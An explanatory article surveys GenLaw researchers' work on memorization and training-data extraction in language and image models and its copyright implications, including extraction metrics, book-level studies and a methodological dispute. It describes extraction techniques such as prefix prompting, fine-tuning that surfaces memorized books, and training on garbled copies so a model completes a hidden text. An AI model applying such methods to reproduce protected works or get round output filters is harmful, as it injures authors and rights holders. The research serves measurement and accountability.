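# GenLaw researchers' work on memorization and extraction, and its bearing on copyright

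## What GenLaw is, and what memorization means

GenLaw, short for Generative AI and Law, is a workshop series and research center where computer scientists and legal scholars work on the legal problems of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other material similar to their training data. It began in 2023, just after several copyright suits against AI companies had reached the courts. Much of its researchers' work concerns memorization, which occurs when a model stores specific pieces of training data in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine the model's outputs. Their measurements matter to copyright because if someone can recover a novel from a model, the model itself may legally count as a copy of the novel.

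The first GenLaw workshop took place in Honolulu on 29 and 30 July 2023, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The law professors Pamela Samuelson and Mark Lemley spoke on copyright in the morning, and Nicholas Carlini, then a research scientist at Google Brain, gave a short introduction to memorization in the afternoon. On the second day, about forty participants met off-site for roundtables, mostly on intellectual property and privacy under US law.

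*Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, by Cooper, Lee and colleagues, records those discussions, and a good part of it concerns vocabulary. Legal scholars had assumed that "pre-training" meant preparing data before training starts, whereas engineers use the word for an early phase of training itself. Many engineers did not realize that "harm" has a specific meaning in law. The group started a shared glossary. "Memorization" also caused confusion, because people outside the field were applying it to image models that imitate an artist's style, which the engineers' measurements do not cover. The analogy to human memorization is misleading too, because an actor sets out to memorize a script, but developers do nothing special during training to the passages that a model ends up memorizing.

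The second workshop, in Vienna on 27 July 2024, turned to UK and EU law. Lee, Cooper and colleagues (2024) report in *2nd Workshop on Generative AI and Law (GenLaw ’24)* that over 400 people attended the Honolulu meeting. The Vienna posters included Cooper and Grimmelmann's *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024), an essay that defines memorization for lawyers and argues about its consequences. By then the organizers also had a standing body, the GenLaw Center, which had co-hosted a meeting in Washington that April on evaluating generative AI systems.

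GenLaw now looks more like a name for a circle of collaborators than a series of events. In February 2026, the GenLaw Center's site, *The Center for Generative AI, Law, and Policy Research*, listed no workshop after the one in Vienna. But the center was still open in October 2025, when Lee wrote on the page *Katherine Lee* that she ran it.

Four of them come up repeatedly in the memorization research. A. Feder Cooper co-founded the center, studies how to draw reliable conclusions from machine-learning methods, and is now an assistant professor of computer science at Yale, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Feder Cooper* page. Katherine Lee is a researcher at OpenAI who previously worked at Google Brain and Google DeepMind. Her papers include reports of extracting training data from language models in 2020 and from ChatGPT in 2023. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell Tech and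 Cornell Law School, wrote the casebook *Internet Law*. Niloofar Mireshghallah studies memorization and privacy. All four organized both ICML workshops, along with a changing group of others.

The 2023 report lists Daphne Ippolito as a joint lead author, but Ippolito is not listed as an organizer of either workshop. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Daphne Ippolito* page, Ippolito is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. So two of the four work for companies that build the kind of model they study.

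Both sides of the copyright debate cite this research. Meta cited a paper by Carlini, Ippolito, Lee and others as evidence that memorization is rare. The U.S. Copyright Office, citing the same paper, replied in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) that even a low rate may not be trivial, given how much data developers use.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function that works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. Fifty tokens are about 37 English words.

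Training begins with random weights. A program has the model predict each token in a passage from the ones before it, compares the predictions with the actual tokens, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual tokens more probable. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". A training step on that sentence makes "people" slightly more probable after "There are few". Other texts continue those three words differently, and over many passages the weights come to reflect general patterns of English. But training doesn't limit the weights to general patterns, and if the adjustments make one particular continuation overwhelmingly probable, the weights have in effect stored that passage.

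Given a prompt, a trained model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, rather than text itself. A separate procedure picks one token, and the program adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Cooper and Grimmelmann formalize this process. For a vocabulary V, the model is a function from V^j, the sequences of *j* tokens, to P(V), the probability distributions over V. The selection procedure is a function from P(V) to V. Applying the two in turn *k* times yields a continuation of *k* tokens.

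The simplest way to pick the next token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely one. It is deterministic, so a model trained on fairy tales will follow "once upon a" with "time" on every run. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. Many commercial systems use some form of sampling, often restricted to the more probable tokens.

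Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's grammatical but meaningless sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the model gave "green" a probability of 20 percent after "Colorless", and gave each later word more than 90 percent. Multiplying these gives the whole continuation a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.146. A program that samples from those probabilities will therefore complete the sentence at least one time in seven, on average. A greedy program given only "Colorless" will complete it either every time or never, depending on whether any other word has a probability above 20 percent at the first step.

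People who use a chatbot reach the model through a larger system run by the company. That system may include filters that block certain prompts or check outputs against a list of protected works before users see them. The outputs users see can therefore differ a good deal from those the model can produce.

### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

Cooper and Grimmelmann count a piece of training data as memorized when four conditions hold.

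1. Someone can reconstruct it from the model. Any method will do. Prompting is the usual one, but a technique for reading text directly out of the weights would qualify as well.
2. The result is an exact or near-exact copy. They set no numerical threshold, since closeness means different things for text, pictures and music, and require only that whoever applies the test does so consistently.
3. The copy takes in a substantial portion of the piece. A stock phrase that happens to occur in an article is not enough.
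4. The copy is of that specific piece of training data. This leaves out an author's general style, which a model may pick up from many examples at once.

A user of the social network X had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. The image does not meet the test for memorization. The character is recognizable, but the training data held no such picture, because Vader has no such accident in the films. The model combined features from many images. Engineers call this generalization, and it is most of what people want from these systems.

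Three more terms describe how memorized material comes out of a model. A model regurgitates training data when it outputs a near-exact copy of it, whatever the user intended. If the user was trying to get the copy, this is also extraction. Reconstruction is the broadest term and means recovering the copy by any method, including prompting.

Suppose a model has memorized a newspaper article about taxi licences. If a journalist pastes in the opening paragraph to see whether the model will produce the rest, and it does, that is extraction. If a student who has never heard of the article asks for help with an essay on taxis and receives the same paragraphs, that is regurgitation without extraction. A filter that blocks both outputs would keep users from seeing the article, but the model would still have memorized it, and an engineer could reconstruct it by running the model without the filter.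 Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as a rough parallel. Its database contains every page of the books Google scanned, but its search results permanently withhold one snippet on each page and one whole page in ten.

Usage varies outside their essay. A year earlier, Cooper and colleagues had written that "memorization" and "regurgitation" were roughly interchangeable, and mentioned the distinction only in a side note. Security researchers often use "extraction" to mean an attack on a model, and define it with technical conditions on what the attacker knows beforehand.

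The finer distinctions matter in litigation. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that GPT models, when given the opening of a *Times* article, would produce long, nearly verbatim passages from the rest of it. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had misused the product, either by instructing the model to regurgitate or by picking its examples from many attempts. If OpenAI is right, the *Times* performed an extraction, and its examples are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter such text. But they are still evidence that the model had memorized the articles, since the later paragraphs were not in the prompts.

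### Three copyright questions

Arguments about AI and copyright tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether a company may lawfully copy works to train a model, whether the trained model is itself a copy of any of them, and whether a given output infringes. An answer to one does not settle the others. A company might copy a million books and end up with a model that has memorized none of them. Another model might have memorized all of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* without infringing, because the book is in the public domain. The pictures of Darth Vader in Telford could raise an infringement claim even though they involve no memorization.

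The dispute over training is mainly about fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the use, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Research on memorization has only limited relevance to that dispute, for instance when a court considers how much of a work reaches the public. It is much more relevant to whether a model is a copy and whether its outputs infringe.

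"Copy" has a statutory meaning here that is wider than the everyday one. In the official text of the US Copyright Act, *Title 17—Copyrights*, on govinfo, copies are material objects that hold a work fixed "by any method now known or later developed", and from which people can perceive, reproduce or communicate it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". Fixed means stable enough to last for more than a transitory period. (Objects that hold only sounds have their own name, phonorecords.)

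The test concerns what someone can get out of an object, and the form of storage hardly matters. Cooper and Grimmelmann use the example of a Blu-ray disc of the film *Barbie*. If its owner transfers the film to a computer drive, at a lower resolution and in another file format, the drive becomes a copy of *Barbie*, because software can play the film from it. The same drive may also be a copy of many other works. Most people would say instead that the drive contains a copy, which is reasonable in ordinary English. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model is, in the statutory sense, a copy of whatever it has memorized, but Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that the model contains no copy of the training data.

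A regurgitated article is clearly a copy, whether or not the model's weights also count as one. But a copied output does not necessarily infringe copyright. The model may have reproduced something no one can own, such as an alphabetical list of the fifty states, or the company may hold a licence. Fair use may also cover the output, and because that depends on the particular use, the same text could be lawful from a free non-profit service and unlawful from a paid one.

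Length does not decide the matter either. One US court found that the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug were enough to infringe the copyright in the film, while another refused protection to the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant". Judges ask how similar two works would seem to an ordinary observer. Computer scientists need a cut-off that a program can apply to thousands of passages, and in most of the early research they chose it with privacy in mind. Carlini, who did much of that work, has explained that for images he wanted a lower bound nobody could dispute, even though it would miss many memorized examples. He has also urged caution about drawing legal conclusions from the results.

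## How extraction is measured, and when a match proves memorization

Most published figures on memorization come from a test called discoverable extraction. The test requires a model and a passage from its training data, usually 100 tokens long.

1. Split the passage into a prefix (the first 50 tokens) and a suffix (the last 50).
2. Give the model the prefix as its prompt.
3. Generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
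4. Compare the output with the suffix. If all 50 tokens match, the passage counts as extracted.

Researchers usually repeat this test on thousands of random passages and report the share of attempts that succeed, called the extraction rate. Meta and Google have published such rates when releasing models. The test works better on models that continue a text than on chatbots, which reply to it. The suffix is usually at least 50 tokens long, because a capable model can often guess a shorter one.

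The test takes little compute, but it misses a good deal of memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, which Meta used to train its Llama 1 models. Given one 50-token prefix, the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 1 produces a greedy continuation that differs slightly from the novel, so the test does not count the passage as extracted. Sampling from the model's probabilities instead produces Fitzgerald's exact words about one time in seven.

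### Probabilistic extraction

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. (Lee and Cooper were co-authors.) Their measure is the chance that the model will produce the exact suffix on one attempt:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability the model gives to one token of the suffix, given the prefix and all the earlier suffix tokens.

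Researchers can compute p without sampling any text. They run the model once on the whole passage, suffix included, and it outputs a probability distribution for the next token at every position. They then multiply together the probabilities of the suffix's fifty tokens. This takes about as much computation as the greedy test, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, so researchers mostly use it on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The studies of books assume that the system samples only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a suffix with even one token outside those 40 has a probability of zero.

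If the model gives each of the fifty tokens in the suffix a probability of 90 percent, the whole suffix has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a suffix as extracted when its probability, p, is at least 0.1 percent. Meeting that threshold requires a high average probability per token, about 87 percent (a geometric mean). At most three of the fifty tokens could have a probability as low as 10 percent, and three could only if the model were certain of the other 47.

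If a text has probability p of appearing in a single attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1 percent, that chance is about 63 percent for a thousand attempts and 95 percent for about 3,000. For small p, the number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance is roughly three divided by p. The *Gatsby* passage, with a p of 14.3 percent, needs 20 attempts for a 95 percent chance.

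Meeting the 0.1 percent cut-off is meant as scientific evidence that the model has memorized the passage. Cooper and colleagues say copyright law might need a different cut-off, since text that takes thousands of prompts to produce may pose little practical risk.

### Near-verbatim extraction

Both measures still require an exact match, so a passage fails if even one token differs, as Cooper and Grimmelmann point out. Ippolito and others showed in 2023 that accepting near matches reveals substantially more memorized text. Near matches are easy to check for with greedy decoding, because there is only one output to compare.

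Near matches are much harder to measure with sampling, because the program has to add up the probabilities of every acceptable variant. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Estimating the total probability by generating text and counting the near matches can take about 100,000 samples for a single passage.

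The 2026 method uses beam search, a standard procedure that follows several continuations at once. At each step, it extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. After the fiftieth token, it keeps all 800 and adds up the exact probabilities of those within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The total is a lower bound because the search may have dropped some variants along the way. The method takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the probability of generating the exact words is 14.3 percent, and the probability of generating either the exact words or a near match is at least 71.6 percent.

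Cooper and colleagues compared the four possible tests on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open-weight model with a public training set.

| Passages extracted | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most inclusive test finds about four times as many passages as the standard one. All four rates stayed close to zero on passages written after the model's training ended.

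Many of the additional matches would look exact to a reader. When the team tested Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages qualified only when near matches were counted. For 1,289 of these, the model had no chance of producing the exact text. For one passage, the model had a 78 percent chance of producing a version that differed from the original only by a space after a dash.

### Measuring a whole book

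An extraction rate averages over many works, but a copyright claim usually concerns a particular one. In the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues therefore tested individual books from end to end, using books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers used for training.

The researchers' program takes 100 tokens from the start of a book, computes the probability that the model will produce the last 50 when given the first 50, moves ten characters forward, and repeats. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, yields about 27,000 overlapping windows. The windows overlap because developers cut books into pieces for training and seldom say where, and because a passage may be easy to extract from one starting point and hard to extract from another a few words away.

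The results go into a figure called coverage. For a chosen probability τ,

coverage(τ) = (characters in at least one suffix with p ≥ τ) ÷ (characters in the book)

Suppose a story is 1,000 characters long and only two suffixes reach the threshold, one covering characters 101 to 300 and the other 201 to 400. The overlap counts once, so together they span 300 characters, and coverage is 30 percent.

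Coverage can be very high for one book even when the average extraction rate across a collection is very low. Llama 3.1 70B has an extraction rate of roughly 0.6 percent on random passages from Books3, yet it has memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. But every window begins with 50 tokens of the real book, so high coverage shows only that someone who already has the text could get it back in pieces, not that the model would recite it from beginning to end.

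### Controls and matched comparisons

A model can reproduce a text without having memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, begin with an absurd example. They gave an instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and asked it to repeat those tokens word for word. It succeeded 70.1 percent of the time, and 70.6 percent of the time on 3,000 entries written after its training ended. The model was copying from its prompt, but someone who tested only the older entries might have reported a 70 percent extraction rate.

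A method that researchers have used in their research has a similar weakness. Schwarzschild and others (2024) use a program to search for a prompt, often gibberish, that makes the model output a chosen sentence. If the prompt is shorter than the sentence, they count the sentence as memorized. The published code often accepted prompts that failed in practice, so Cooper and colleagues changed the test for success before trying the method on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. The model couldn't have memorized Brunson's remark, so passing the test doesn't prove that it memorized Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

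The usual safeguard is a negative control, running the same test on text the model cannot have memorized. The 2025 book study used two kinds. In the first, researchers tested books from Books3 on Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the only extractable text was in four small areas of famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible, which Phi 4 had very likely seen elsewhere. In the second, they tested Llama models on four books published in 2025. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely suffix in one of these books, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the 0.1 percent cut-off.

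These results help answer the popular objection that a model sampling at random will eventually produce any text by luck, as a monkey at a typewriter would eventually type Shakespeare. The fair baseline is similar prose that the model has never seen, because a good model writes fluent English by default and is far likelier than a monkey to hit on a real sentence. The objection also ignores the number of attempts. Luck is a poor explanation if a model produces a passage once every seven tries but would need quadrillions of tries to produce comparable unseen prose.

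Controls like these show that false positives are rare at a given cut-off, but the cut-off itself was a judgment. *First Principles* derives it from the controls, in what its authors call a matched comparison. The researcher collects passages that the model has not seen and that resemble the passage under test in source, format and length, then computes the probability of each in the same way. The passage under test gets a p-value:

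p-value = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of controls)

The p-value is the passage's rank among itself and all the controls, divided by the total number of passages ranked. If four of 5,000 controls do at least as well as the passage, the p-value is 5 ÷ 5,001, or about 0.1 percent. An unseen passage from the same kind of source would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it would reach the top five about once in a thousand tests. A researcher who claims memorization only when the p-value is 0.1 percent or lower will therefore wrongly claim it for an unseen passage at most 0.1 percent of the time.

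The guarantee covers one passage at a time, and it depends on how well the controls match that passage. If the controls are harder to predict than the passage, the threshold will be too low. If some of them contain old text, the threshold will be too high, which makes the test more conservative. A passage that fails the test may still be memorized, since another prompt might lead the model to produce it.

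The paper's main test of this kind used Wikipedia and the base version of OLMo 2 32B. The researchers took 5,000 passages from entries dated 2021 to 2023 that were in the training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They ran the greedy test with 50-token prefixes and two suffix lengths.

| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
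| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the rate at which the same test would flag text the model had never seen. With 10-token suffixes, it is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. With 50-token suffixes, it is based on a single control, which turned out to contain older text. The floor is a larger share of the apparent rate for shorter suffixes. With one-token suffixes, the model matched 65 percent of the training passages and 58 percent of the controls.

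The advantage of long suffixes is clearer when researchers use probabilities instead of greedy outputs. To hold false positives to 0.1 percent, a 10-token suffix needs a probability above 95 percent, whereas a 50-token suffix needs only about nine in a million. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers can show memorization for 1.06 percent of the training passages at 10 tokens and 2.64 percent at 50, even though the raw rate is lower at 50. By this measure, the book study's probability cut-off of 0.1 percent was about a hundred times stricter than necessary, at least for text like Wikipedia's. Cooper and colleagues also criticize several papers that count short matches without matched controls, including *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which accepts runs of five words.

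### Memorized text that nobody could extract

The p-value doesn't work for a single book, because neighbouring windows share most of their text and the book isn't a random sample. The researchers instead paired each of four books from Books3 with a later book by the same author, such as Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* (2003) with *The Secret of Secrets* (2025). They removed quotations of older material from the later book, found its most probable remaining window, and rounded that probability up to the next power of ten. They counted any window of the older book with a higher probability as memorized.

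For Llama 3.1 70B and the Brown novels, the threshold was 10⁻²¹, and 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* lay above it. Only one window passed in Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, which is also from Books3, so the method doesn't flag everything in the training data.

A probability of 10⁻²¹ is far above what the model assigns to nearly all of Brown's unseen prose, but it is too low for anyone to obtain the text in practice. A 95 percent chance of generating such a passage at least once would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. The paper therefore reserves the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and that someone could almost certainly obtain in a realistic number of attempts. With an illustrative limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable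 verbatim, and 18.7 percent if near matches count.

The 68.5 percent figure is less reliable than the 12.3 percent figure because it depends on a single control book and has no false-positive rate, although requiring a probability 100,000 times higher still leaves 55.6 percent. The 12.3 percent figure assumes random sampling. Beam search, which takes about as much computation as 20 samples, recovered exact text covering another 1.8 percent of the book that sampling would not reach within the limit.

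### Can a model complete text it never saw?

Some researchers doubt that a match proves memorization, even when the passage is fairly long. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch. For each model, they collected passages in which it reproduced 25 tokens exactly when given the 25 tokens before them. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed up to 40 percent of those passages.

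The team searched the training data for a random selection of the surviving passages and found near-copies of every one, which the filter had missed because of small differences. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share that survived fell to about 1 percent, and what remained was mostly predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. The choice of passages may matter too. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the exact-deletion experiment on a smaller OLMo 2 model, reports that many of the passages the model had memorized were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions.

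Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They made up to 2,000 garbled copies of a recent text, replacing about half the tokens at random, and trained existing models on them. Even a model with half a billion weights could then complete the original exactly, although a search of the training data for matching passages would have found nothing.

Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy of a passage is practically the same as the passage. In their view, a model that completes the text after training on near-copies has memorized it, so the experiment is not a counterexample. They also object that Liu's team did not remove near-copies from the text it treated as unseen. That is a fair criticism of the 40 percent figure, but they overlook the stricter filter, which must have removed most near-copies. The stricter result still supports their position, since almost all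 the completions disappeared. Liu's team did establish the narrower point that a completion is good evidence that the model learned the passage from its training data, but weaker evidence that the data contained that exact string.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object more generally that a model can output a string it hasn't memorized. With the right prompt a model will output almost any string, and a model that can add will give the correct sum for numbers it has never seen together. They prefer to measure memorization by how much better the trained model compresses a passage than a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of one in a million, encoding it takes about 20 bits. If the trained model gives it one in a thousand, encoding it takes about 10 bits,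 so the trained model has memorized about 10 bits of the passage. By training small models on random strings, which leave nothing general to learn, they estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. That limits the total a model can memorize, but it doesn't show which books the model has memorized.

The two approaches are more alike than the dispute suggests. Morris and colleagues compare two models on the same text, while the matched comparison tests one model on two sets of texts. Both can handle the arithmetic example. If a model correctly answers sums from its training data, it should do about as well on new sums of the same difficulty, so the matched comparison would give no grounds for claiming memorization.

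## What has been extracted from language and image models

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

Models are much more likely to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, as much text does in collections of web pages. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used training collection. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on versions with repeated passages removed, then had each model write 100,000 texts with no prompt. More than 1 percent of the tokens written by the model trained on the original C4 were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Removing duplicates cut that share about tenfold without making the models worse at predicting new text.

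In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini, Ippolito, Lee and others ran the greedy test on the GPT-Neo family, whose models range from 125 million to 6 billion weights and share one public training set. Extraction rose steadily with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and prompt length. A model ten times larger completed about 19 percentage points more of the test passages. The largest model completed 33 percent of them when given 50 tokens and 65 percent when given 450, so a rate measured with short prompts is a lower bound on how much can be extracted.

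Those rates are high because the team picked many passages that appear repeatedly in the training set. On a more representative sample, the largest model had memorized at least 1 percent. To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the team also tested GPT-2, an older model trained on different data. It completed about 6 percent of the test passages, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

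### Image models

Image generators also memorize training pictures, though the best-known study recovered very few. Carlini, Ippolito and others tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it has a picture that matches the caption. Different noise normally gives a different picture, so a model that keeps producing the same one has probably memorized it.

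The team began with the 350,000 training images that had the most near-duplicates, since those were the most likely to have been memorized. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all. A program then looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another. It compared two pictures by cutting them into tiles and measuring the difference between the worst-matching pair of tiles, because comparing whole pictures tends to match any two with the same plain background.

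The researchers then compared the candidates with the training images. Ninety-four met their numerical definition of a near-copy, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109, or about one in 3,200 of the images they tried. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, so the rate for ordinary images would presumably be lower, though the researchers intended the count as a lower bound.

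An image doesn't have to be repeated in the training data to be extracted. The team tried to extract 500 unusual images from Google's Imagen and recovered three, each of which appeared only once in the training data. The same approach recovered nothing from Stable Diffusion, even with 10,000 unusual images.

*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) helps explain why image models don't copy more of their training data. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained small diffusion models on image sets of different sizes. The models began to produce good pictures after about the same amount of training regardless of the set's size. Copying began later, and the delay grew in proportion to the number of images. A developer with a large collection can therefore stop training well before copying begins, although the experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones and did not include images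 repeated hundreds of times in the collection.

### Books in open-weight models

The most detailed evidence on whole works comes from the book study by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, which uses the sliding-window method described in the previous section. The first version appeared in 2025, and the 2026 revision covers 200 books and 14 open-weight models in more than 3,000 experiments. The books include bestsellers, public-domain works, and titles by authors who are suing AI companies.

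As far as this method could detect, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. The exceptions include several books in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized nearly all of *1984* despite its low average extraction rate.

At a cut-off of 1 percent, ten times the study's usual one, coverage for Llama 3.1 70B differs by a factor of about 240 between two books. Coverage is 90.89 percent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 0.38 percent for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a suit against Meta.

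The figures also depend heavily on the cut-off. In the study's first version, 42 percent of the Harry Potter book consisted of passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of producing in one attempt. The figure for Llama 1 65B, an earlier Meta model of nearly the same size, was 4.4 percent, so size alone can't explain how much of a book a model memorizes.

The researchers also replaced the 50-token prompts from the real book with only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, and had Llama 3.1 70B continue from its own output without random sampling. It produced nearly the whole novel, in order and almost word for word. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) includes a sample from the final chapter that differs slightly from the printed book. By then the model had been working from its own text for some 300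 pages, and it was still following the novel despite its errors.

A person with that model and the opening words could obtain a nearly complete copy without owning the book. The result may not hold for other books or models, even where coverage is high.

The low figure for *Sandman Slim* also doesn't establish that the model stored almost none of it, since memorized text can be too improbable to extract. The study tested the models without a company's filters, so its percentages may be far higher than what an ordinary user would see.

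Production models have such filters, but in January 2026 a team that included Cooper reported recovering text from four production models released in 2025. The amount ranged from a small part of a book to nearly all of one. Neither that study nor *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the other main study of books in production models, covered any model released in 2026, so it is uncertain how much the newest systems would reproduce.

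### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90 percent of some copyrighted books after the researchers gave them additional training on other texts. Cooper, who had organized the GenLaw workshops with Mireshghallah, published a critique in September. Cooper had sent the team some objections before the paper came out, and decided to make them public after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper in court.

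The argument is mainly about how the team arrived at its percentages. They tested 81 books by 47 authors, dividing each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. For each excerpt, they gave the model a detailed summary and collected 100 attempts to write the passage. A program then looked for every run of five or more consecutive words that an attempt shared with any part of the book. It discarded five-word runs that also appeared in the summary, and pooled what was left:

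five-word coverage = (words of the book in at least one matching run) ÷ (words in the book)

Cooper illustrates this with an invented novel in which Oscar "put two cups on the table" and waits for the kettle. If the model writes that Oscar set two cups on the table before going outside, the five words "two cups on the table" match and count as covered. If the novel contains that phrase six times, this one match covers all six. The book study also reports "coverage", but its measure requires the model to produce a whole 50-token passage, or about 37 words.

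Both sides accept that the models reproduced some long passages from memory. The longest run in a single output was 467 words, from *The Hunger Games*. Cooper agrees that neither chance nor hints in a summary could explain a run of hundreds of words. She also thinks it very plausible that additional training could reveal a great deal of undiscovered memorization.

It is harder to tell where the models got these passages. Liu and colleagues searched two large public collections of web text for the 50 longest runs from each book and found no exact match for 61 percent of them. Since 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection, they infer that some of the models probably trained on complete pirated copies. But the share without a match falls to 26 percent when the search ignores capitals and punctuation, and this figure is more relevant because a model can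 learn a passage from slightly different copies. The two collections also don't include the whole web, so the unmatched passages may appear elsewhere online. Books with more ratings on the site Goodreads tended to have higher coverage, which fits the earlier findings on repetition, since people quote and repost popular books more often.

#### Short matches

Cooper's first objection is that five words are too few to show memorization. Any fluent writer will eventually write "two cups on the table," and the procedure gives the model 100 attempts at every excerpt. Thousands of weak matches don't add up to strong evidence unless the researchers also measure how many would arise without memorization. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 percent, although no output shared a run of more than 20 words with its excerpt.

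One such case is Ali Hazelwood's *The Love Hypothesis*. GPT-4o's coverage of the novel is 43 percent, but its longest run in a single output is 17 words. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, the same model has coverage of 92 percent and a longest run of 394 words. Only the *Coraline* result comes with strong evidence of memorization, so the two percentages can't be read simply as larger and smaller amounts of the same thing.

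Cooper also complained that the paper did not give the lengths of the matches. The current version gives them but doesn't cite Cooper's critique, so it is unclear whether they were added in response. Depending on the experiment, 77 to 90 percent of the covered words lie only in runs of five to nine words, while 2 to 6 percent lie in runs of 50 or more.

Liu and colleagues cite the longer runs as evidence that generic phrases do not explain the coverage, and for a few books they are right. Runs of at least 50 words, well above the usual standard, account for 69 percent of *Coraline* and about 44 percent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* with GPT-4o, and 42 percent of *Sapiens* with Gemini. For the typical book, though, the new figures support Cooper, because most of the coverage comes from matches too short to be evidence by themselves.

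#### Hints in the summaries

The second objection is that the summaries may reveal the novel's wording. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "That night, Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". A summary might mention Frodo, his companion Sam, and a decision to go down to the marsh. A capable model could then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having seen the novel. The program would count all eight words, because no five of them appear in a row in the summary.

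Liu and colleagues tested whether fuller summaries led to more copying. On average, a summary contained 57 percent of the proper names in its excerpt and about 20 percent of the other significant words. Across 73,170 excerpt-model pairs, they compared four measures of this overlap with the longest run of text the model reproduced. All the correlations were close to zero, with none above 0.09.

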